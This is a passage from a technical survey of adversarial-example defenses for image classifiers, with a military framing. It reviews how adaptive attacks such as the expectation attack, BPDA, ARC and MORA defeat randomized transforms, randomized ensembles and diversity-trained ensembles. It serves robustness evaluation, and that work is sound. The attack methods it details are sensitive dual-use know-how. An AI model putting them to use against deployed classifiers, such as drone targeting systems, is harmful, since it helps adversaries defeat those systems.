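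Random resizing kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried, but 0.0% against the expectation attack, which changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws. If one draw in ten had given the right answer on a typical image, the attack would have succeeded on only about 35% of images, but it succeeded on all of them. Almost no draw, therefore, gave the right answer. The combined attack also cut the accuracy of the best of Guo and colleagues' defenses from over 60% to 0%, within the smallest perturbation budget that they had considered.

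Testers can often spot gradient masking without knowing the cause. Athalye and colleagues list these signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
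- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Xie and colleagues' own results contained the first sign. The 32.8% figure came from a one-step attack, while the multi-step attack left 62.9%. The attacks used unequal budgets, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern should have prompted a harder test.

Athalye and colleagues also rejected the argument that a model is safer if attacking it takes more computation. They wrote that robustness does not increase when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Adversarial training without any randomness did better than six of the seven defenses. The version by Madry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the same pixel limit, while those six had 9% accuracy or less in the 2018 tests. The seventh had 55% accuracy, but on MNIST digits, which are much easier to classify.

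### An error in the attack

According to Athalye and colleagues, Dhillon and colleagues had tested activation pruning only against a one-step attack. Athalye's team averaged ten draws per step and reported reducing the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. That result was wrong because Carlini had left out a step when he rewrote the defense for the test, as *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains. The original method classified each image many times and averaged the outputs. Without the averaging, Carlini had to draw twice as many activations to keep accuracy on ordinary images at about 83%, which weakened the defense.

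The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it forced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images. But images prepared on the unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time, a sign of masking. Dhillon and Carlini therefore took the direction for each step from the unpruned network and checked the answer on the randomized one, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

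They found the mistake only because both teams had published their code. A military evaluator who tests a classified defense on a rewritten copy could make the same mistake in either direction, and fewer people could catch it.

Activation pruning, Guo and colleagues' random crops, and Xie and colleagues' contest entry also averaged many random draws before classifying an image. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that such an average is a deterministic classifier, so the attacker again has a fixed target. Averaging can be worthwhile when it comes with a proof of robustness, as it does for some kinds of random noise, but none of these defenses offered one.

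### The barrage of random transforms

Raff and colleagues (2019) tried to make the changes too varied for an attacker to average over. Their barrage of random transforms, or BaRT, applies several changes to each image in random order and strength. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes ten groups of changes, among them swirling, zooming, added noise, JPEG compression and conversion to gray. Picking k of n changes in random order gives n!/(n − k)! possible sequences, or 30,240 for five out of ten, not counting the random strengths.

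Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was up to 24 times as accurate as adversarial training under attack on ImageNet. In response to the 2018 work, they included the expectation attack and BPDA in their tests. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA attack in that evaluation was ineffective and had probably overstated BaRT's robustness. BPDA may have failed because it needs a good approximation of the transformation, and a stack of swirls, zooms and color changes is hard to approximate.

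Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this type they could, choosing the transformations carefully and tuning their settings by automated search. It was not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but became much more robust when they trained it on images from their own stronger attack.

Four months later, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defenses that had held up against tailored attacks. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested BaRT on four networks, and it kept between 0% and 11% accuracy under the expectation attack with BPDA. They were promoting a rival defense, but their result agrees with Sitawarin and colleagues' finding.

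### Randomness against accuracy

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason to expect these failures. A random change protects the classifier only to the extent that the classifier's answer varies with the change. That variation also causes mistakes on ordinary images, so engineers train the classifier on randomly changed images until its answer stops varying. The classifier then gives the same answer to an image and to its resized copy, so an altered image that fools it once fools it whichever random change is applied.

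Later measurements mostly fit this argument. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests of BaRT on the ResNet-v2 network, going from five random changes to ten reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 51% to 38%. Accuracy against an attacker who used plain PGD and ignored the defense rose only from 23% to 24%.

*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar trade-off in a newer defense, which combines random resizing with a smoothing filter and JPEG compression to stop attacks that slow a network down instead of fooling it. The strongest settings held the attack to 2.3% of the maximum slowdown, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.5% to 51.4%. The mildest settings kept accuracy at 79.1% but let the attack reach 12.1% of the maximum. Goyal and colleagues argue that the expectation attack would take the adversary much more time, but they did not run it.

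The argument does not prove that randomness must fail, because the random draw can have little effect on how a network classifies ordinary images and still matter for altered ones. Resizing barely affected Xie and colleagues' networks on ordinary photographs, but a random resize stopped nearly all the multi-step attacks computed on the plain network, probably because those attacks had pushed each image only just across the decision boundary. The expectation attack overcame this defense by finding altered images that the network misclassifies on every draw. A defender would need versions of the classifier that agree on ordinary images but share few weaknesses. In the linear model, this means shrinking the shared part of the weights until the attacker's budget is too small to exploit it.

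### DRIFT, a recent claim to survive averaging

Guesmi and Shafique's DRIFT places four small trainable filters in front of an existing network and picks one at random for each image. They train the filters to keep the network's answers correct while making the filters' gradients point in different directions. They measure how far two filters share a weakness by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

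On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 per pixel, they report the following accuracies. The attack is PGD averaged over five draws per step.

| Network | Ordinary images | Under the expectation attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 53.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 50.4% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 56.7% |

When the filters were trained without the terms that separate the gradients, accuracy under the same attack fell below 10% on all four networks. The separation clearly matters against this attack, but it also makes an average over a few draws noisier, so a weak estimate of the gradient direction could explain part of the gain.

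Guesmi and Shafique ran these tests themselves, and their own appendix suggests that the main figures are too high. It reports the accuracy of ViT-B/16 as the attacker averages over more draws:

| Budget per pixel | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

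Five draws per step is fewer than the 10 to 30 that *Stochastic Security* gives as typical, and it is an odd choice against four filters. If the defender draws each filter with equal probability, five draws miss at least one of the four on about 77% of steps, while 20 draws do so on about 1%. The attacker could instead run all four filters and get the exact average in four passes, one fewer than the main test used. With so few filters, even an attack on the exact average loss can miss the most damaging input. The 38.6% at 4/255 is therefore best read as an upper limit on this network's robust accuracy.

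The paper's text also highlights 60.2% accuracy for ResNet-v2 under the expectation attack combined with BPDA, although the expectation attack alone is stronger and leaves 53.8%. DRIFT's filters already have usable gradients, so BPDA only replaces a correct direction with an approximate one. Dhillon and Carlini had warned in 2020 that BPDA often weakens an attack.

Even 38.6% is far above the 5% to 7% that BaRT kept on the same network in the same paper, so separating the gradients may help. An outside team could check this with a modest experiment that needs only the four filters and the network. An adversary who recovered an unencrypted drone running DRIFT would have both.

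## Drawing one network at random

DRIFT draws one of four small filters for each image. Other defenders, including Roy et al. and Sengupta et al., train several complete networks and draw one of those. They modeled the defense as a game in which the attacker chooses from a fixed list of attacks. Later theorists let the attacker choose any input within the perturbation budget.

### Why no fixed classifier settles the game

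Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, asked whether any fixed classifier could be the best answer to every attack. In their game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker moves each input by up to the budget. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium, meaning that for any fixed classifier and fixed attack, at least one side could gain by changing its own choice alone.

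A model that separates trucks from bare ground shows why. If altering an image takes a little effort, the attacker alters only the trucks close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. A strip on the truck side of the boundary is then left with only the occasional patch of ground that looks like a truck, so the defender should relabel the strip as ground. But then any truck in the strip is classified as ground without being altered, so the attacker stops altering those trucks. The strip fills with trucks again, and the defender should change the label back.

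The proof assumes two classes, with data from both everywhere in the input space. It also assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty, either for each input altered or for the size of the change, with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The proof needs the penalty because Pinot and colleagues found a case without it in which the game does reach an equilibrium: the attacker pushes every input toward the boundary and the defender has no useful reply.

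Their second theorem shows that randomizing helps. For any fixed classifier, a second one can be trained to perform best against the strongest attack on the first. Choosing between the two at random, with odds that favor the original, gives a lower penalized error than using the original alone. An attack that fools one of them tends to fail on the other. In an example with a handful of data points, the attacker succeeds on 8 points against the original, 7 after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against the mix.

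This theorem also assumes that the attacker does not randomize. It doesn't give the size of the gain, which can be tiny. The probability of drawing the original must exceed both λ and 1 − λ, and the mix can't improve on the original by more than the probability of drawing the partner. If the attacker faces almost no penalty for altering an input, as with a truck crew that has plenty of paint, λ is close to 0, and so is the guaranteed gain.

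### When the attacker randomizes too

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) dropped the penalty and let both sides randomize. Its first example has only three possible inputs, each a point on a line. In terms of trucks, the input is a patch of ground at position 0 half the time, a truck at −1 a quarter of the time, and a truck at 1 a quarter of the time. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

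Model L labels anything left of −½ a truck, and model R labels anything right of ½ a truck. Each misses one of the two truck positions, so each is wrong on a quarter of ordinary inputs. Under attack, each is wrong on every input, because the attacker moves the trucks it would otherwise detect to 0 and moves the ground to the side that the model labels "truck". If the defender draws L or R with equal probability, the attacker has to move the ground either left or right, and either move fools the drawn model only half the time, so the error falls from 100% to 75%.

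Meunier and colleagues then proved that the game has no duality gap, meaning that the lowest error the defender can guarantee by committing first equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee by committing first. As in the smaller games, neither side loses by revealing its odds. The theorem requires an error measure that has an upper limit and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Right-or-wrong scoring on two classes qualifies if the network's output changes smoothly with its input and its parameters.

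The theorem guarantees that the attacker has a best strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one. It also shows that randomizing can do at least as well as the best fixed classifier in the same family, but not that it can do better. Finding good odds for real networks is a separate problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, pointed out that the methods Meunier's team used for neural networks came with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. They offered an algorithm with such a guarantee, though their proof covers an idealized version that runs in continuous time.

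### A large gain and the attack that removed it

Pinot and colleagues based a training method, boosted adversarial training, on their second theorem. They adversarially train one network, then train a second on images that fool the first. The defender draws the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%.

Pinot and colleagues tested the mix on CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attack followed the exact average of the two networks' errors, as an expectation attack does. The mix kept 55% accuracy under attack, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network, and was slightly less accurate on ordinary images (80% against 83%). On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it kept 40% under attack, against 26%. The researchers cautioned that their method came with no proof of robustness for the trained networks.

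Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt the defense and attacked it with a method of their own, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). These are some of their robust accuracies under per-pixel budgets of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Random pair, averaging attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
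| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The pair looks far better than the single network under the averaging attack but worse under ARC. The same reversal appeared with all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. The table's comparison isn't quite fair, since the single network faced PGD and the pair faced ARC. But another experiment varied the odds of drawing each network and attacked every mix with ARC, and accuracy was highest when the defender always used the hardened network.

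### Two linear classifiers

An example with two linear models, A and B, shows why the averaging attack fails. Each model has a weak direction, which is the shortest path from the image to its decision boundary. Suppose that both models classify the image correctly, that each boundary is 0.8 away, and that the attacker can move the image a total distance of 1. The defender draws A or B with equal probability.

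If the weak directions are 120 degrees apart, their average points halfway between them, 60 degrees from each. A move of length 1 in that direction brings the image only 0.5 closer to each boundary, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. It fools neither model, so the evaluator reports 100% accuracy. But a move of length 1 straight toward A's boundary goes 0.2 past it. That input always fools A and never fools B, so the true accuracy is 50%.

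If the weak directions are only 60 degrees apart, the direction halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. Moving the image the same distance in that direction brings it 0.87 closer to both boundaries, which fools both models and reduces accuracy to 0.

| Angle between weak directions | Halfway move, distance gained toward each boundary | Accuracy the averaging attack reports | True accuracy |
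|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 0% | 0% |
| 90° | 0.71 | 100% | 50% |
| 120° | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |

Randomizing therefore helps only when the models' weak directions conflict. Here they conflict above about 74 degrees, where the halfway move no longer reaches both boundaries. This threshold rises with the attacker's budget, so an attacker who can move the image by more than 1.6 fools both models even at 120 degrees.

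Restarting the averaging attack from other points doesn't necessarily help. PGD maximizes a graded measure of error, which also rises when a model is right but less sure. If both models' weights have length 1, the usual measure totals 1.11 for the halfway input at 120 degrees and 1.04 for the input that fools A, so PGD moves toward the halfway input even though it fools neither model. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where ten random restarts raised the pair's measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%.

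They proved that, for linear models, each step of the averaging attack is an ordinary PGD step against a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble. They warned that this flaw can inflate the results of training methods that push the models' gradients apart. DRIFT trains its filters toward right angles, and Guesmi and Shafique tested it with averaging attacks.

### How ARC searches

ARC goes through the models one at a time. For linear models it works like this:

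1. Start with the model that the defender draws most often, and move the image by the full budget in that model's weak direction.
2. Take the next model. Add just enough of its weak direction to cross its boundary, and shrink the total change back to the budget.
3. Keep the new change if the ensemble is no more accurate than before. Otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Continue until every model has had a turn.

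For neural networks, ARC treats each network as linear close to the current image, takes small steps and repeats the whole pass many times.

With linear models and two classes, ARC always finds an input that fools at least one model, if such an input exists and all the models start out correct, but it may not find the most damaging one. In the 60-degree case, a single pass with the published settings brings the image 0.92 closer to B's boundary and only 0.798 closer to A's, so it fools B but narrowly fails to fool A. The averaging attack fools both. A tester should run both attacks on each image and keep the result that is worse for the defense.

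*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues, 2023) found that none of the attacks on randomized ensembles existing at the time had both of the properties a good attack needs. It proposed the lattice climber attack, which has guarantees for linear two-class models. ARC's figures are also upper limits on robust accuracy.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried three CIFAR-10 networks that another team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each kept about 87% accuracy under attacks prepared on the others and almost none under attacks prepared on itself. If an attacker could use only these single-network attacks, picking one of the three at random with equal probability would give about 58% accuracy, since two of the networks would resist any given attack. Accuracy was 43.4% under the averaging attack and 14.9% under ARC. Although the single-network attacks rarely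 transferred, some inputs fool two or three of the networks at once.

### How much an ensemble can gain

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when randomizing between two classifiers helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be their error rates under attack. Let c be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same altered input. An even draw then has an error rate of

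½(r₁ + r₂ − c)

and it beats the better classifier only if c is greater than the difference between r₁ and r₂. If it isn't, the defender should always use the better classifier. Uneven odds are never the only best choice, which agrees with Vorobeychik and Li's result for their own two-classifier game. With three classifiers, the defender needs to compare only ten sets of odds.

If both classifiers have an error rate of 55% under attack and c is 20%, drawing either one with equal probability gives an error rate of 45%. If c were 55%, its maximum, the error rate would be 27.5%. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect c to be small in practice because attacks transfer.

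The result explains why the 2020 recipe failed. The partner network has no robustness of its own, so r₂ is 100%, and no choice of odds can bring the pair's error below 50%. An attack that fools the hardened network wherever possible, and the partner everywhere else, gives a tighter limit. If the hardened network alone keeps 42% accuracy, the 80/20 mix is right at most 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 45% of the time. The reported 55% was therefore too high, and attacking each network separately would have shown this.

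For larger ensembles, let r₁ to r_K be the classifiers' error rates under attack, from lowest to highest. Whatever odds the defender uses, the ensemble's error is at least the smallest of r₁, r₂/2, r₃/3 and so on up to r_K/K, and at most r_K. An ensemble is thus never less robust than its worst member. By the lower limit, an ensemble of five networks that each fail on 58% of attacked images could in principle fail on as few as 12%.

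Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, fell far short of that. It begins with an adversarially trained network. It then copies the latest network, trains the copy on attacks against the whole ensemble, copy included, and repeats this until there are enough networks. Including the copy keeps it from becoming as vulnerable as the partner in the 2020 recipe. On CIFAR-10, five small networks trained with BARRE kept 47.4% accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0% for one network. Five networks adversarially trained independently from different random starting points kept 45.8%, so most of the gain came from having several robust networks. With two larger designs, BARRE gained between three and four points.

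The stronger argument for drawing one network is that it takes less computation. Four ResNet-18 networks with their outputs combined kept 52.15% accuracy under attack and needed 4.4 billion arithmetic operations per image. BARRE's four networks kept 52.13% and needed 1.1 billion, because only one ran per image. The device still has to store all four, and BARRE was less accurate on ordinary images, at 83.5% compared with 85.1%.

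### When a fixed classifier does as well

Other theorists had meanwhile proved that the best fixed classifier can be as robust as any random one, which seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) showed that whether randomization helps depends on which fixed classifiers the defender can use.

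For a given image, they add up the probabilities of drawing each model that the attacker can fool separately, then subtract the largest total probability of models that a single altered image can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. In the linear example, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at 120 degrees and 1 − 1 = 0 at 60 degrees. They proved that an ensemble's error under attack equals its members' average error under attack minus the average gap. Drawing at random therefore beats the best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error.

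That compares the ensemble with its own members. The advantage disappears, at least with two classes, if the defender may also build new fixed classifiers out of them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every random two-class classifier, some fixed classifier is at least as robust. The fixed classifier labels an input "truck" whenever the share of draws that would label it "truck" exceeds a certain cutoff.

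Drawing a model at random is equivalent to drawing a cutoff at random between 0 and 1 and comparing it with that share. An attacker hiding a truck wants to push the share as low as possible, so the same altered image is best against every cutoff, and hiding the cutoff does not help the defender. The random classifier's error is the average of the errors at each cutoff, and at least one cutoff must do at least as well as that average.

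The three-position example works the same way. Models L and R never both output "truck", so the share is never above one half. With a cutoff below one half, the fixed classifier is wrong on every attacked input. With a cutoff of one half or more, it always outputs "ground" and is wrong on half of the attacked inputs. These two error rates average 75%, the rate Meunier and colleagues found for the random draw, so the better cutoff has a lower error rate under attack than the draw. But a classifier that always outputs "ground" never finds a truck, and it is wrong on half of ordinary inputs, while the random draw is wrong on a quarter.

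The fixed classifier that matches a randomized ensemble is a weighted vote of its members, so it has to run all of them. Drawing one network therefore still takes less computation, despite the theorem. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also identified families of models in which randomizing adds nothing. For any two members, these families already contain the classifier that outputs "truck" when both members do and the one that outputs "truck" when either does. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input, while keeping their performance.

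The cutoff argument depends on having two classes, and a military classifier usually has more. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study the case of several classes with discrete inputs, and concluded that randomization can play a crucial role there.

### Drawing among different defenses

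The ensembles above consist of similar networks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* presents GaME, a method that draws from very different defenses, including BaRT, adversarially trained networks and spiking networks, which pass signals as pulses. GaME runs every attack on one list against every defense on another and records the accuracies in a table. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find how often to draw each defense to get the highest accuracy against the worst attack in the table.

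Roy and colleagues solved a similar game, but GaME includes an attack, MAGE, that optimizes a single image against several defenses at once. The defender may also draw a small group of models and let them vote. Attacks on one defense seldom worked on another, with an average transfer rate of about 22% on CIFAR-10.

The best mix kept 63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the best single defense, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 96.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, it kept 24.5% against 11%. The 45% baseline is uncertain because the paper lists the same defense at 52% elsewhere. The table does not include the ARC attack. MAGE adjusts how much weight it gives each model but still follows a blend of their gradients, so 63% is an upper limit.

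The paper's highest scores, 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet, come from a version that can label an image adversarial instead of classifying it. It does this when the models' vote has no clear winner, and the scoring treats the label as a success. An analyst could use such a warning to take a second look at a strangely painted truck, but a drone with no operator link would need a way to respond to it without human help. The warnings also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 96.2% to 82.9%.

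## Ensembles trained to disagree

A defender with enough computing power can run every network on every image and combine the answers, instead of drawing one network at random. Such an ensemble usually averages its members' scores for each class, although some count votes. It tends to be more accurate than its members on ordinary images because their errors partly cancel. Under attack, the benefit depends on how often the members fail on the same image.

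### Failing together

Suppose two classifiers judge the same input and fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent (ρ = 0), both fail on 1% of inputs. At ρ = 0.5, both fail on 5.5%, so the second classifier prevents only half as many failures as an independent one would. At ρ = 1 it prevents none.

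Software engineers ran into this problem long before neural networks became common. Some critical systems run several programs written by separate teams and take a majority vote, on the theory that the teams will make independent mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran each version on a million random test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

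Nobody was trying to make those programs fail, but an attacker chooses the inputs to a classifier, and the correlation between two classifiers' errors depends on their inputs. Two networks might each be wrong on 10% of ordinary images, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, so that both are wrong on 2.8%. If an attacker searches around each image and finds a change that fools both networks on 70% of images, the rate at which both fail rises from the 2.8% measured in testing to 70%.

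*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* introduces the Common Weakness Attack. It searches for an altered image that is close to each model's worst nearby input, in a region where the error stays high if the image shifts a little. Such images also transfer better to models the attacker never had.

Voting among an ensemble's members, like a majority vote over random draws, helps only while the members are usually right. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined ten ordinarily trained networks by taking the mean or the median of their scores. The ensemble resisted very small changes to the image better than one network did, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

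### Combining weak defenses

An ensemble can combine defenses, not just networks. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one. One of their cases was feature squeezing, which classifies three versions of each image: the original, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy. If the three answers differ too much, the system flags the image as an attack. The designers paired color reduction, which removes small changes to many pixels, with smoothing, which removes large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% accuracy at telling altered images from ordinary ones, but the attacker in their tests didn't know about the detector.

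He and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge. They measured how much an image had to change to fool each component, taking the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes as the distance. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.205 with smoothing and 0.214 without it, so smoothing added nothing. Reducing the number of colors raised the distance to 0.945, more than four times the undefended distance, but that is a typical change of only about 1.7% of the brightness range per pixel value. The combined detector was not much harder to fool than color reduction alone.

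Warren He and colleagues got a similar result with three detectors that other teams had designed separately. Fooling all three took only slightly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. The altered images often transferred from one detector to another, which may explain why adding detectors helped so little. The experiments used only about 100 images from each of two small datasets, but the amounts of distortion were close enough that a larger sample would be unlikely to show a large benefit.

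### Rewarding different mistakes

Other teams trained the members of an ensemble to differ. ADP, a method by Pang and colleagues (2019), trains several networks together and rewards differences in how they spread probability over the wrong classes. Every network should classify a photograph of a truck as a truck, but one might rank "ship" second and another "frog". Pang and colleagues hoped that an attacker who pushed the image toward one wrong class would fool only some of the networks.

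Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked ADP and twelve other defenses from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Three of the defenses were ensembles:

| Ensemble | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
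|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

All three sets of figures are for CIFAR-10, with the attack budget given as a fraction of the brightness range (0.031 is 8/255). EMPIR's accuracy fell even though the new attack had less than a third of the original budget.

ADP's designers overestimated its robustness, mainly because they stopped PGD after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and trying three times on each image cut it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered image the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered it to 0%. The published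 results had contained a warning sign, since ADP scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network.

In the error-correcting design, each network answers a different yes-or-no question, created by randomly splitting the ten classes into two groups. The pattern of answers identifies the class, and the right class should still be the closest match after a few wrong answers. Reported accuracy was nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray square. No classifier could recognize those squares, so the attack had to be failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to numerically unstable steps in the code. Removing them cut accuracy to below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class brought it under 5%.

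EMPIR takes a majority vote of one normal network and two networks that store their internal numbers with only two to four bits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by running 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. They meant this as a first try, because an attack only has to fool two of the three networks and averaging doesn't take advantage of that. It worked so well that they didn't need a better attack.

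### Separating the gradients

GAL trains the members of an ensemble so that their gradients point in different directions, as DRIFT does with its filters. *DVERGE* (2020) tested a GAL ensemble of three networks and found 88.3% accuracy on ordinary images but 9.3% at the smallest attack budget. It also found that an eight-network ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy against a white-box attack at a budget of 0.02 but 0.4% against attacks transferred from other models, a sign of gradient masking.

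DVERGE trains each network on images that fool the others. The paper reported better white-box accuracy than earlier ensembles and the best resistance to an attacker who trains a copy of the whole ensemble as a surrogate. *TRS* (2021) added a requirement that each network's error change smoothly as the image changes. Its tests show why smoothness matters. Networks trained only to separate their gradients kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.02, but 0% under other attacks with half that budget, which is another sign of gradient masking.

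With the smoothness requirement, TRS kept 50.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 in one of those tests, against 39.1% for DVERGE and 13.8% for ADP. At 0.02, the three kept 15.8%, 13.0% and 0.9%. Even by their developers' own figures, these ensembles lose most of their accuracy when an attack changes each pixel by at most 2% of the brightness range.

Dbouk and Shanbhag later found that no member of the ensembles trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS was robust on its own. The training had only made attacks on one member less likely to work on another.

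In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu argued that existing attacks had overestimated the robustness of these ensembles because the members' gradients partly cancel. Their attack targets the ensemble's combined answer and reweights each network's gradient at each step according to how easily that network can be attacked. Under this attack, most of the ensemble defenses they tested had about 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

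They also found that an averaging ensemble can be wrong while most of its members are right. Suppose four of five networks give "truck" 60% and "bare ground" 40%, and the fifth is certain of "bare ground". The average probability of "truck" is 48%, so the ensemble answers "bare ground". The attacker only had to fool one network completely and make the others less sure.

Ensembles have also disappointed outside image recognition. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam on five datasets and found that combining models did not guarantee more robustness against an adaptive attacker. The paper reported better results from training on a mix of several attacks with optimized weights, though it was testing its own method. The attackers had to keep the malicious program working, which is closer to the constraint on a truck crew than a limit on pixel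 changes is.

### Disagreement inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to get an ensemble's benefits from a single network. Their defense, which shares its name with their paper, has three parts:

1. The system makes four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. The network receives all four copies together. The small involuntary movements of the human eye inspired this step.
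2. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each give an answer of their own. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer leaves most earlier layers still answering correctly, and that an attack on early layers does not fool the late ones.
3. A voting rule called CrossMax combines the answers in a way that keeps one very confident layer from outvoting the rest.

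Suppose that an attacker has badly fooled one of three layers on a picture of a truck:

| | Score for "truck" | Score for "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 0 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 |

Averaging gives "frog" 6.7 and "truck" 2.7, so the attacker wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores. Layers A and B now give "truck" 0 and "frog" −4, while layer C gives them −20 and 0. CrossMax then subtracts the highest score in each column, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it takes the middle score for each class. "Truck" gets 0 and "frog" gets −4, so the answer is "truck", and the attacker has to fool a second layer. (When it combines layers, the published version uses the third-highest score instead of the middle one.)

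The best version combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They tested it with the randomized-model version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong automated attacks. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best published defense. Attacks on the network also produced recognizable pictures of the target class instead of noise, as earlier researchers had seen with networks that really were robust.

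CrossMax should have raised some suspicion because the layer that supplies the deciding score can change whenever the attacker changes the image, so the direction that PGD follows can also change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called this a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" and considered it a strength. They tested variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients.

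### From 62% to 11%

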